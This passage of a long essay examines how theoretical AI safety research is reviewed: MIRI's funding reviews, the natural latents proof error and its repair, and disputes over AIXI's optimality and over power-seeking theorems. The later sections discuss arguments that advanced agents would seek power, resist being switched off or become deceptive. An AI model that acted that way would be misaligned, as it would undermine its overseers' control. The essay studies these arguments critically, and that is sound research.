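| Novelty | First working system of its kind | One outsider knew of nothing quite like it, the other of several people on similar questions | New results, but of little value according to one outsider |
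| Difficulty | About 20 people could have started it, and would need under a year | No estimate | From a day or two to a month or two |
| Relevance to safety, according to advisers | Typical, or less promising than usual | No special claim, or less promising than usual | No special claim, or less promising than usual |

The nine reports contain five technical objections, all to Paper 4, if the problems in Lemmas 7 and 8 are counted together. Judging by the reports and replies alone, only the misuse of a random number is clearly an invalid step.

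### The grant and MIRI's replies

The reviewers generally found MIRI's work nontrivial but unimpressive, with Paper 1 the main exception. Open Philanthropy compared the whole output with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that the research had little potential to reduce AI risk relative to the alternatives.

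Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research, having considered amounts up to $1.5 million a year. Its reasons had little to do with the papers. MIRI had worked on AI risk when few others did, might draw more people into the field and had spent a lot of staff time on the review. Open Philanthropy also thought its own assessment might be wrong.

Before the reviews, Open Philanthropy asked Soares what he expected. He thought there was a 10% chance that outside reviewers would call Paper 1 good, 20% for Paper 3 and 8% for Paper 4, and that the most likely verdict on each was "meh". He was too pessimistic about Paper 1. He correctly predicted that someone would complain about Paper 4's neglect of standard tools. His worst prediction was that he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws, because they found one in a proof he had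 helped to write.

MIRI had also predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without longer conversations, whether or not it had made progress. If lukewarm reviews are equally likely either way, they are not evidence about progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a senior researcher at MIRI, added that the most useful ideas would probably have simple cores, so reviewers would think they could have come up with those ideas themselves. This is a fair objection to judging research by its difficulty, but it has no bearing on the gaps in Lemma 7.

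After the grant, a critic argued publicly that MIRI should have submitted the papers that were most impressive by academic standards, since people doubted its technical quality. The critic found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing and thought weak research explained the result better than misunderstanding did. Soares replied that he and Open Philanthropy had misunderstood each other. The reviewers had assessed Papers 3 and 4 separately, but he regarded them as a single result, because the interesting discovery was that their methods were hard to combine, and attempts to combine them had led to logical induction.

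Soares had also submitted work on how agents can learn to predict one another, and had given it a better than 40% chance of a good verdict. Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria. There were few papers to choose from, since MIRI had published only ten on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. The choice of papers makes the review weaker evidence of MIRI's ability, but MIRI was still responsible for mistakes in a paper it had already made public.

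### Dewey's estimate and the "Logical Induction" review

Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research, and in 2017 he published his assessment, including his disagreements with colleagues. He expected parts of it to be wrong, but thought people outside his small circle should be able to correct a definite statement of his views without waiting for him to revise it privately.

He estimated about a 10% chance that this research, if it matured, would significantly help people build safe AI. He first arrived at about 20%, given that its theories might not fit real systems and that few AI researchers supported it. He then halved the figure because training AI systems to reason from human examples and feedback looked more promising, and might leave little for MIRI's theories to add. One reader objected that this alternative might look better only because fewer people had criticised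 it.

Dewey treated the reviewers' lack of enthusiasm as evidence against the research. He thought prejudice against MIRI's unfamiliar style was a weak explanation, because the reviewers had described the papers accurately and some had praised Paper 1. Yet he believed that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance, and he blamed social dynamics and poor communication for the fact that few philosophers championed it. He justified the difference by saying that a few philosophers who had seriously studied the decision theory work had convinced him of its value, and that he knew of no comparable support for the rest of MIRI's theory. Schwarz's referee report shows that he would not have been one of those philosophers.

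A machine learning researcher provided support of that kind the same year, in a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction (the confidential Result 5 of 2016). In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) attributes the decision "largely" to this review and to the fact that Open Philanthropy had made more grants in the field, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

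Open Philanthropy described the reviewer as interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding by machine learning researchers, but did not name them or reproduce the report. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes the same description and adds nothing about the reviewer's reasoning. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviewer worked through the proofs or was mainly impressed by the ideas.

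A funder that keeps consulting experts will also eventually find one who is enthusiastic. If each expert independently had a 10% chance of loving a mediocre programme, the chance that at least one of 13 would love it is about 75%. This calculation probably overstates the problem here, because the new reviewer was unusually well qualified and had read a stronger result than the papers sent out in 2016. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that it was still sceptical after considering all its advisers' opinions, and that it would not generally make such a grant because of one review. In 2019 it granted MIRI another $2.65 million over two years, and its view of the basic arguments for and against had changed little.

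### How funders choose theory now

Open Philanthropy's reviewers read finished papers, so they could find a faulty lemma. Funders that invite proposals usually have no proof to check yet. The Alignment Project, a grant fund run by UK AISI, received more than 800 applications in its first round and awarded 60 grants. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a government announcement of 20 February 2026, reported total funding of £27 million.

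Applicants first submitted a description of their problem in up to 500 words, with a short plan and budget. AISI judged these on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical results and the team's ability to deliver. It planned to announce the shortlist a week after the deadline, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks to improve the proposal with an expert called a Research Sponsor. A panel that excluded the applicant's sponsor assessed the final version, and each organisation funding the project could also score it by its own criteria.

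UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports a shortlist of 101, so most of the rejections came at the first stage. The winners include economists who plan to model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users, and how designers could influence that behaviour by choosing what the system remembers. Reviewers can assess whether such a model is worth building and whether the team can build it, but they cannot find errors in modelling assumptions that the team has not yet chosen. An experienced alignment researcher, whom UK AISI offers grantees to discuss ideas with, might notice such an error later. At the end, the fund's staff read a final report to check whether the team has delivered what it promised, which does not establish whether its theorems are true.

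Funders also have to keep reviewers independent. OpenAI and Anthropic help fund the Alignment Project, and both could have a commercial interest in what it supports. ARIA, a British research agency, uses reviewers without conflicts of interest for its Safeguarded AI programme and keeps their assessments independent of the programme director. ARIA explains that the director still makes the final recommendations and considers the whole portfolio, so a proposal may be rejected for reasons unrelated to its quality.

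The Unjournal, a nonprofit that pays experts to evaluate research and publishes their evaluations, is closer to the 2016 review because its evaluators read finished work. It has covered forecasts of existential risk, economic growth and a survey of expert opinion on AI safety practices. In April 2026, the team was still asking whether to cover more technical safety research without duplicating the Alignment Journal, according to its discussion document *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation*.

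The same document shows that such a review can be slow to start. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards, might be approaching a practical limit. He based his calculation on slopes he read from charts with values missing from their axes. The Unjournal considered itself well placed to audit this chain of estimates, but six months later it knew of no independent audit and was asking whether one was still worth doing.

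## How a wrong proof was found and repaired: the natural latents theorem

In October 2025, two readers showed that a theorem John Wentworth and David Lorell had published on LessWrong was false. A clarification could answer most of the Open Philanthropy reviewer's objections to Lemma 7, but not this one. Wentworth and Lorell had already used the theorem to prove a larger result, and had rewritten a paper because of that result. They and their critics worked through the problem in public comments, which record both the mistake and how the two had missed it.

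### Natural latents and the resampling claim

A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain what people do observe. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the example of a gas at equilibrium. Take two separate regions of the gas as the things observed and the temperature as the latent. The temperature has two useful properties:

- **Mediation:** once you know the temperature, the detailed state of one region tells you nothing more about the other.
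- **Redundancy:** you can work out the temperature from either region alone.

A latent with both properties is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell study natural latents to learn when one agent can be sure of expressing its concepts in terms of another's. For example, a human and an AI system may describe the same world differently. Real examples usually have the two properties only approximately, so the theory needs a measure of error.

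Wentworth and Lorell used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it from a distribution P to a distribution Q, divide each outcome's probability under P by its probability under Q, take the natural logarithm, and average the results using P's probabilities. In symbols, this is Σ P ln(P/Q). The order of the distributions matters. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.51 from P to Q and about 0.37 from Q to P.

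Redundancy involves two errors, one for each source. A source's error is how much it adds about the latent once you know the other source. Both errors are zero when the two sources carry exactly the same information about the latent.

Resampling replaces the latent with a random guess, made with the correct probabilities by someone who sees only the second source. Once you know the second source, the first adds no information about the guess, so one of the errors becomes exactly zero. The theorem in Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) is that the other error is at most 9ε if both original errors were at most ε. This is plausible because, if two sources give nearly the same information about a latent, a guess made from one should be nearly as predictable from the other.

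### The three steps of the proof

1. **Scale down the errors.** Show the latent only with some small probability z, and otherwise show a fixed blank that carries no information. Every error is then z times its old size. If the theorem failed for any distribution, it would therefore also fail for one with errors as small as you like, so it is enough to prove it for tiny errors.
2. **Approximate the divergence.** For tiny errors, replace the KL divergence with a second-order approximation, 2Σ(√P − √Q)². This is twice the squared Hellinger distance, which treats the square roots of the probabilities as coordinates and measures the ordinary straight-line distance between two points.
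3. **Add up the distances.** Line up four forecasts: of the latent from the second source, of the latent from both sources, of the latent from the first source, and of the guess from the first source. Neighbouring forecasts are on average at most √ε apart, ignoring a constant factor. The first two gaps are small because of the redundancy conditions. The third is small because averaging two sets of forecasts in the same way cannot move them further apart. The two ends are then at most 3√ε apart, and squaring gives 9ε.

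The scaling in step 1 works, and so does the geometry in step 3. The mistake is in moving from step 1 to step 2. A second-order approximation to the KL divergence is reliable when the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1 for every outcome that matters. Scaling down shrinks the probabilities of the informative outcomes under both P and Q, but it does not change their ratio.

The following example, which is not from the posts, illustrates the problem. Suppose an event has probability 0.1z under P and 0.9z under Q, so it is nine times as likely under Q however small z is. As z shrinks, the exact divergence approaches 0.58z and the approximation approaches 0.80z. Both go to zero, but the approximation stays about 38% too high.

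| Probability under P | Probability under Q | Exact divergence for small z | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1z | 0.9z | 0.58z | 0.80z |
| 0.9z | 0.1z | 1.18z | 0.80z |
| z | 0.000001z | 12.8z | 2.0z |

An approximation that is too high does limited damage. The last row is a more serious problem because the approximation there is less than a sixth of the true value, and more extreme ratios would make that fraction arbitrarily small. The last row therefore invalidates the proof's final step, which infers that the true error is small because the approximate error is small.

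### A counterexample that looked like a rounding error

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood recall in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they were starting a project to get some experience with proofs about natural latents. They had planned to try for a bounty that Wentworth and Lorell had offered for the larger result, but Wentworth and Lorell published their own proof and closed the bounty just before the project began. Gillen and Harwood decided to work through that proof instead and try to improve its bounds.

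They had read through the argument carefully and felt confident of every step. Then they looked for numerical evidence that the factor of 9 could be lowered, and their program returned a case in which the ratio was above 10. One of them was "totally convinced" that this was a numerical error and spent a full day looking for it in the code. They repeated the calculation with sympy, software that can work to any chosen precision, and the result held. They went back to the proof only after this check, and found the bad step. They estimated that the discovery took about 20 hours of work, and that understanding and verifying it took several more days.

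A made-up example shows why such a result looks like a bug. Two sensors monitor a machine for a rare fault. The first is perfect. The second catches every fault but gives as many false alarms as real ones. The latent is whether there is a fault, which happens with probability δ.

The first sensor determines the answer, so the second adds no information and that error is zero. In the other direction, the first sensor adds information only when the second has sounded, which happens with probability 2δ. In that case, the two possible answers are equally likely until the first sensor is read, so this error is 2δ ln 2, or about 1.39δ.

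When the guess is resampled from the second sensor, it is "no fault" if that sensor is quiet and a coin toss if it has sounded. Someone who knows only that the first sensor is quiet gives the guess "fault" a probability of about δ/2, which jumps to 1/2 when they learn that the second has sounded. Because the KL divergence uses a logarithm, the penalty for this jump grows as faults become rarer. The remaining error is roughly (δ/2) ln(1/δ) + 0.15δ, which exceeds any fixed multiple of δ once δ is small enough.

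| Probability of a fault | Remaining error ÷ larger original error |
|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 2.6 |
| 1 in a million | 5.1 |
| 1 in a trillion | 10.1 |
| 1 in a trillion trillion | 20.0 |

With these sensors, the ratio stays within the theorem's limit of 9 until faults are rarer than about one in 50 billion. The theorem also assumes that every combination of values is possible. Some combinations are impossible here, but giving them tiny probabilities would barely change the figures. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so a programmer who sees an inequality fail only at such small probabilities has good reason to suspect the arithmetic.

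Wentworth and Lorell had suspected it too. Before publishing, they had searched numerically for the worst case and plotted the results. The largest ratio they accepted was about 8 on the theorem's scale, just inside the limit, and they attributed some irregularities in the plot to failures of the search program. After Gillen posted the counterexample, they said they had found similar ones, with almost all the probability on one outcome, and had also taken them for numerical error. Both pairs trusted the proof more than the numerical results, but only Gillen's pair recalculated.

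Gillen and Harwood found that sympy sometimes dropped precision without warning, which affected a few of their calculations, and they switched to Mathematica.

In another comment under the post, a reader wrote that the scaling step "feels like magic" and made them suspicious, but that everything else made sense. One of the authors agreed that the technique felt powerful, and explained that they had tried the approximation first and connected it to the scaling afterwards. The scaling step was valid, but the error in the argument was right next to it.

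### How long the error stood

The resampling theorem was public by 22 August 2025, when the larger proof that cites it went up. Lorell wrote on 31 October that Gillen and Harwood had shown the flaw about two weeks earlier, so it went undetected for about eight weeks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By 22 August 2025 | Wentworth and Lorell publish the resampling theorem |
| 22 August 2025 | They publish the larger theorem that depends on it |
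| 4–5 September 2025 | They publish a rewritten paper on natural latents |
| About 17 October 2025 | Gillen reports the flaw and a counterexample |
| 31 October 2025 | Lorell publishes a repaired resampling theorem |
| 8 January 2026 | Gillen and Harwood report that the larger theorem is still unproved |
| 11 August 2026 | Lorell publishes a new proof of the larger theorem |

Eight weeks is quick compared with the years that an inexact formula for best-of-n sampling went uncorrected. But the speed owed a lot to luck. Gillen and Harwood began a project on natural latents just as the proof appeared, and they had time to spend several days on one argument. ARIA, the British research agency, paid for Harwood's work on it. A conference reviewer with four papers to assess in four weeks would have struggled to spend that long on one argument.

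A broad review would not have replaced them. In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published an audit of natural abstractions, the wider programme that includes natural latents. The programme explores the idea that different minds converge on the same concepts. The resampling proof came two years later, so the audit could not have covered it. The proof was also in a part of the programme that had changed. An earlier post on the mathematics, also called *Natural Latents*, describes a good treatment of approximation as "a major piece missing previously", and the faulty step was a claim about approximation.

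### The authors' response

Wentworth and Lorell answered the counterexample with a series of numbered updates in the comments. Gillen had argued that the next term in the expansion did not vanish as the errors shrank. In the first update, Wentworth and Lorell replied that the whole expansion is multiplied by P, which does shrink, so the term goes to zero and the flaw was "not obviously" fatal. They were right that the term goes to zero, but the divergence goes to zero just as fast, so the term's share of the divergence does not fall.

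By the next update they had looked at the code and accepted the problem. They then changed the numbers in the counterexample, using probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹, and found that the ratio grew as they made the case more extreme. Gillen and Harwood separately worked out a case in which the ratio goes to infinity, so replacing 9 with a larger number would not make the theorem true.

In the fourth update, Wentworth and Lorell wrote that they were more than 80% confident that this was a "fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory". They had used the KL divergence in nearly all their previous work on natural latents, and they began to wonder whether it was the wrong measure.

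Gillen and Harwood were more optimistic. They had spent much of a week looking for a counterexample to the larger theorem without finding one, so they expected that somebody could prove it another way. This was reasonable, because refuting the resampling theorem had left the larger theorem without a proof but had not shown it to be false.

In later public updates, Wentworth and Lorell proposed a general rule for how errors accumulate when one imposes several conditions on a distribution in turn. Lorell soon refuted the most general version numerically. The two then proved a narrow version with some help from a language model. In this version, the error from imposing both redundancy conditions on the original distribution, one after the other, is at most the sum of the errors from imposing each alone. This bound holds even for the KL divergence, because the original distribution supplies the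 weights in the average. The false theorem used weights from the resampled distribution, which can give a lot of weight to outcomes that were originally rare. A commenter later identified this change of weights as the likely reason the theorem failed.

### A repair with a different measure

On 31 October, Lorell gave a proof for a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. This divergence is the mean of two KL divergences: that of P from the average of P and Q, and that of Q from the same average.

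In that average, every outcome has at least half the probability it has under P and at least half the probability it has under Q. The ratio inside the logarithm therefore never exceeds 2, and the logarithm never exceeds 0.69. In the sensor example, this stops the rare jump from adding more and more to the divergence.

The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is also a true distance, so the distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. This let Lorell add up distances as in step 3 without scaling anything down or approximating. If ε₁ is the redundancy error for the source used in the resampling and ε₂ is the error for the other source, the remaining error is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)². When both equal ε, this bound is 9ε, the same as in the false theorem. Lorell also proved a similar bound for the mediation error, which the first post had not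 covered.

He tested the result on a system of three binary variables, using random sampling and a search designed to break the bound, and found no violation. This is weak evidence, because the sensor example also has three binary variables and appears to obey the false theorem at any probability that a random search is likely to reach. The proof, which is short and contains no approximation, is better evidence.

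The repaired theorem measures error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, whose meaning is less clear here than that of the KL divergence. The KL divergence measures how much worse you do at predicting or compressing data if you use the wrong distribution. One commenter argued that this is exactly what minds should want to keep low when they choose concepts. Lorell conceded that the Jensen–Shannon divergence looks "somewhat ad-hoc" by comparison, and was unsure whether to switch the whole theory over to it. The repaired theorem is sound, but it may use the wrong measure of error, which would be a flaw in the model rather than in the proof.

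### The theorem that depended on it

The larger theorem connects two kinds of natural latent. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell's post of 22 August, illustrated them with a bathroom mirror that may be foggy and skin that may have goose pimples. The temperature helps to predict both. Once you know whether the mirror is foggy, your skin tells you almost nothing more about the temperature, but you still don't know the exact temperature. That makes it a stochastic natural latent. A deterministic natural latent is one whose value you can read off from either source alone, such as whether the temperature is on the foggy side of a threshold. (One of the authors added that this works only if the mirror and the skin respond at about the same temperature.)

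Wentworth and Lorell claimed that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one with errors not much larger. They had spent most of four months on the problem. In their proof, they first used resampling to make one redundancy condition hold exactly. They then considered latents that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another, and showed that merging some of these latents' values makes them deterministic.

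Resampling was essential to this. In the comments, one of the authors called it "load bearing" and explained that when they optimised latents numerically without it, the result often lacked the structure they needed. They also said they had originally found the argument by assuming that resampling added no error, which they wrongly thought they had already proved. The August theorem replaced that assumption with an explicit bound on the error, but the bound was also wrong.

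Readers congratulated the authors, who expected the result to be a foundation for nearly all their later work on natural latents. Within two weeks they had rewritten a paper around it. An earlier version, prepared for the ILIAD proceedings, had dealt with stochastic latents. The forum edition of *Natural Latents* calls that version "mediocre" because every guarantee about translation came with an ugly caveat. Deterministic latents allowed a cleaner account, and the August proof seemed to show that using them lost no generality.

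The discovery did not invalidate the paper's own theorems. The main theorem is that if one latent accounts for all the dependence between the sources, and each source alone determines a second latent, then the first latent also determines the second. When the conditions hold only approximately, the error is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. The theorem is about deterministic latents, so it doesn't rely on converting stochastic latents into deterministic ones, and another researcher has since given a shorter proof. The discovery removed only the authors' reason for thinking that deterministic latents cover every case they care about.

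Gillen and Harwood kept working on the conversion. Two simple deterministic latents are always available, a constant and a copy of one source. The constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is all the information the sources share. The copy has no mediation error, but it is hard to predict from the other source unless the sources are closely related. Harwood showed that the error of the better latent is never larger than the smallest of three quantities: the information the sources share, and the uncertainty left in each source given the other. If every stochastic latent had an error of at least some fixed fraction of that minimum, the theorem would follow.

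A commenter ruled this out in general with a short example. In it, two strings of 2k random bits agree on the first k bits and are independent on the rest. The shared half is a natural latent with zero error, yet all three quantities equal k bits. The proposal's other evidence was numerical. In systems where each source had two or three possible values, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

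Lorell published a new proof on 11 August 2026, almost a year after the first. It covers two sources with any finite number of values, keeps the KL divergence, and bounds the total deterministic error by a constant times the total stochastic error. A proof assistant checked it, and Lorell did not write it out in ordinary prose. The constant was 1,771, far worse than the factor of 9 in the original claim, but readers quickly reduced it, and one brought it below 7. Another calculation showed that no constant of 2 or less will work, so the smallest possible constant is between 2 and 7. The searches that stopped at 1.82 had therefore missed the worst cases, as one might expect, since they covered only small systems.

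### Which posts warn their readers

The August 2025 post on deterministic latents now begins with a note that a step in the proof was invalid and that the authors could not repair it. The note also points to the new proof, so readers who follow an old link to the post learn both facts before reading the argument.

In the forum edition of the paper, an update beside the sentence about the August proof says that the proof had a "fatal flaw" and that the problem is still open. The proof was flawed, but the statement that the problem is open has been out of date since 11 August 2026. The preprint dated 5 September 2025 does not state the failed theorem, so there is nothing in it to retract.

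The resampling post, where the mistake was made, still states the false theorem and presents the proof as complete. It has no warning at the top, at least in the copy on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. Gillen's counterexample is in the comments, so a reader looking only for the factor of 9 may miss it.

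## When the proof holds but the claim does not

Gillen and Harwood refuted the resampling theorem with a single numerical counterexample. A theorem with a valid proof has no counterexamples, so a critic who thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from it has to argue about definitions, assumptions or what a cited theorem contains. Such disputes can last for years. Four of them concern ideas that have shaped how safety researchers picture advanced agents: that an idealised agent called AIXI is optimal, that most goals give an agent a reason to seek power, that a competent agent must act as if it maximises a single score, and that a debate between two AI systems favours the honest one.

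### AIXI and a test that no policy fails

Marcus Hutter defined AIXI in 2000 as an agent that could learn to act in any environment that a computer program can simulate. It starts by giving each of these environments a weight, which is larger for environments with shorter programs. Each extra bit in the program roughly halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight of one that takes 10. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, and adjusts the weights as it observes more. No program can carry out this calculation exactly, but theorists have used AIXI as a model of ideal intelligence.

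"Ideal" needs a definition, because no agent can do best in every environment. An agent that already knows which environment it is in will beat one that has to find out. Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, therefore proved that AIXI meets a weaker standard, Pareto optimality. A policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Suppose there are only two environments and three policies. Policy A scores 0.9 in the first environment and 0.4 in the second, B scores 0.5 and 0.8, and C scores 0.4 and 0.3. A and B are Pareto optimal because each has the highest score in one environment. C is not, because A beats it in both.

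Hutter proves in a few lines that no policy can do at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. By definition, AIXI has the highest possible average reward over all environments under its own weighting, which gives every environment a positive weight. A policy that beat AIXI in this way would have a higher average, which is impossible.

Hutter called Pareto optimality only "a necessary condition for an agent aiming to be optimal", and repeated the remark in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. But a necessary condition is informative only if some agents fail it. Thirteen years after the original theorem, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

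To see why, suppose one policy always does nothing, and a rival policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. At some point, after the same history, the two policies must act differently. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that replays this history and then gives the agent the maximum reward of 1 forever if it does nothing at that point, and 0 forever if it does anything else. A program can simulate this environment by storing a finite history and one action, so the environment belongs to the class. The rival does worse there than the idle policy, which contradicts the supposition. The same construction works for any policy and any rival.

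Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". Any policy that reaches the critical moment and makes the same choice also gets the maximum reward, so a buddy environment does not reward only one policy. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe an environment that enforces one policy throughout. It behaves normally as long as every action agrees with the chosen policy, and gives no reward after the first deviation.

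They use this second environment to show how much AIXI depends on its starting weights. If they give the environment enough weight, AIXI can be about 99% sure that any deviation means zero reward forever. It then values every deviation at less than 0.01, and keeps to the chosen policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It can't learn that this belief is false, because the punishing environment and the normal one produce identical observations until it deviates. Suppose the policy predicts a sequence of bits and gets only every third bit right. AIXI keeps following it, even though it averages a third of a point per prediction and tossing a coin would average half a point.

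AIXI's other claims to optimality are not much stronger. It gets the top score on Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but only if the measure and the agent use the same starting weights. If the weights differ, AIXI can score close to the bottom, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the top. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI's remaining optimality results were all either trivial or dependent on a subjective choice.

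In this case the critic was also the author of the original theorem. Leike and Hutter still thought that AIXI might serve as a gold standard for AI, if understood as relative to a choice of weights. They hoped for a more natural choice, though one earlier attempt to find it had failed. They also considered a different standard, which requires an agent's average performance to approach the best possible from any situation it is in. AIXI does not meet this standard. Another agent does, but an agent can also meet it by falling into a trap it cannot escape and then acting as well as possible there. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) later extended the Pareto result to a narrower class of environments, so restricting the class in that way does not make Pareto optimality a useful standard.

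### What the power-seeking theorems count

AIXI's optimality matters mainly to theorists, but the claim that advanced agents will seek power is part of the case that AI could be catastrophic. For many years people argued about this claim informally. Some researchers thought that an intelligent agent would try to gain resources and stay switched on, whatever its goal. Others replied that this treated machines like people. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the argument with theorems.

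The main idea is to count options. Suppose an agent can go left or right. If it goes left, somebody switches it off. If it goes right, it can settle in any of three rooms. The agent cares only about the reward for where it ends up, and always chooses the highest. If the rewards for the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4.

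Turner and colleagues avoided assuming independent draws by taking any reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards to the outcomes. With rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 arrangements, and the 4 is on the right in 18 of them and on the left in 6. In the theorems, "most" means that at least as many arrangements favour the side with more options as favour the other side. The theorems give further conditions under which the count is not a tie.

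Turner and colleagues' definition of power follows the same logic. An agent's power in a position is roughly the reward it could obtain from there, averaged over many possible goals. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the left path gives an average of 0.5. The right path lets the agent choose the best of three such rewards, which averages 0.75, so the agent has more power there. They also applied the theorems to the video game Pac-Man. A player caught by a ghost ends in one final state, while a survivor can settle into thousands of patterns of behaviour. Most reward functions therefore make it better to survive, although few resemble the game's real score.

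"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" lists many of its own limits. Its theorems cover optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, and Turner et al. expected the main conclusions to generalise but had not proved it. They conjectured that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but admitted that they did not yet understand formally when seeking power would disempower anyone. They also noted that designers try to choose good rewards, which makes some arrangements of rewards likelier than others. The introduction overclaims when it describes the work as grounding the claim that "highly intelligent agents will tend to seek power", because the theorems are about reward functions and optimal policies.

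A trained system can differ from the agent at the fork in two ways. Training may not find the optimal policy, and the reward used in training may not describe what the system ends up pursuing. Turner and colleagues address the second difference in a footnote to a later preprint version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They write that the paper assumes rewards reasonably describe a trained agent's goals, and that this is roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward for winning, and false in others. The footnote cites a text from 2022, so it was added after the paper was published at NeurIPS in 2021.

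Turner was moving away from the optimal-agent picture before the conference. In a September interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he called objective maximisation an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties that people want from an AI system. He did not retract the theorems, and used them to explain his doubt. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) acknowledged that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and extended the argument to other ways of making decisions.

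The fork shows why this extension is possible. Suppose a clumsy agent picks the best of the four outcomes 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. It goes right with probability 90% if the best outcome is on the right, and with probability 30% if it is not. So in 18 of the 24 arrangements it still probably goes right. The extension depends on the agent following the rewards about equally well wherever they are. Experiments, not the extended theorem, would have to show whether real training works like this.

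Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies misleading and said he regrets spending thousands of hours proving power-seeking theorems. He went further in March 2024 in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), attacking several of the field's standard arguments, including one that uses counting to conclude that a trained system would probably be deceptive. A commenter replied that Turner had refuted a version of the counting argument that counts mathematical functions, and that the people best known for counting arguments did not endorse that version.

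The most detailed criticism from outside the field came from David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University. His working paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raised five challenges. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concentrates on three.

One objection is that the theorems suggest only that an agent would resist being switched off, while the argument for catastrophe depends on agents pursuing enough power to disempower humanity permanently. An agent can value having options without valuing them above everything else. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law.

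Another challenge concerns how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad replaces the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting sheep in different ways. In a small version, the left path leads to five dream states and the right path still leads to three rooms. The best of the eight outcomes is then on the left five times in eight, so by the same count most reward functions send the agent to Dreamland. If this is a real prediction, engineers have an easy way to make agents harmless. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with this reply, but it gives up the method. If similar outcomes should count as one, nobody can count them without knowing what the agent cares about, and the theorems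 were attractive because they seemed not to require that knowledge.

Thorstad's remaining challenge is about what the number of rearrangements shows. An agent that gives 4 to being switched off and 1, 2 and 3 to the rooms goes left, even though 18 rearrangements of its values would send it right. The count would matter if training were about equally likely to produce any arrangement, but designers work hard to make some arrangements more likely than others. Turner and colleagues had made nearly the same point in their discussion, so the dispute is about how much weight the count deserves, not whether it is correct.

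Thorstad also criticises informal arguments for power-seeking, but his evidence there is weaker. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. A chatbot's answer about what it would do is poor evidence of how a more capable agent would act.

No one in this dispute has found an invalid step in the proofs. The disagreement is about whether anything useful about trained systems follows from the theorems. Turner, who proved them, now doubts that it does.

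### The missing coherence theorem

Turner assumed that his agents maximise reward. A separate line of argument tries to show that any sufficiently capable agent will act like some kind of maximiser. An agent maximises expected utility if it gives each outcome a number, multiplies the numbers by the outcomes' probabilities and chooses the action with the highest total. For about fifteen years, people in AI safety argued roughly as follows. Theorems show that an agent that cannot be described this way is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, which leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. Advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies. They will therefore act like maximisers, which people expect to seek resources and resist shutdown. Grace (2021) stated the idea carefully in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, but cautioned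 that the situations in which a non-maximiser loses out may never arise.

In early 2023, Elliott Thornley (who posts as EJT) denied in *There are no coherence theorems* that the theorems in the first premise exist. He had looked up the results that people cited.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it does not support the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | An agent can be described as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms | It does not mention dominated strategies |
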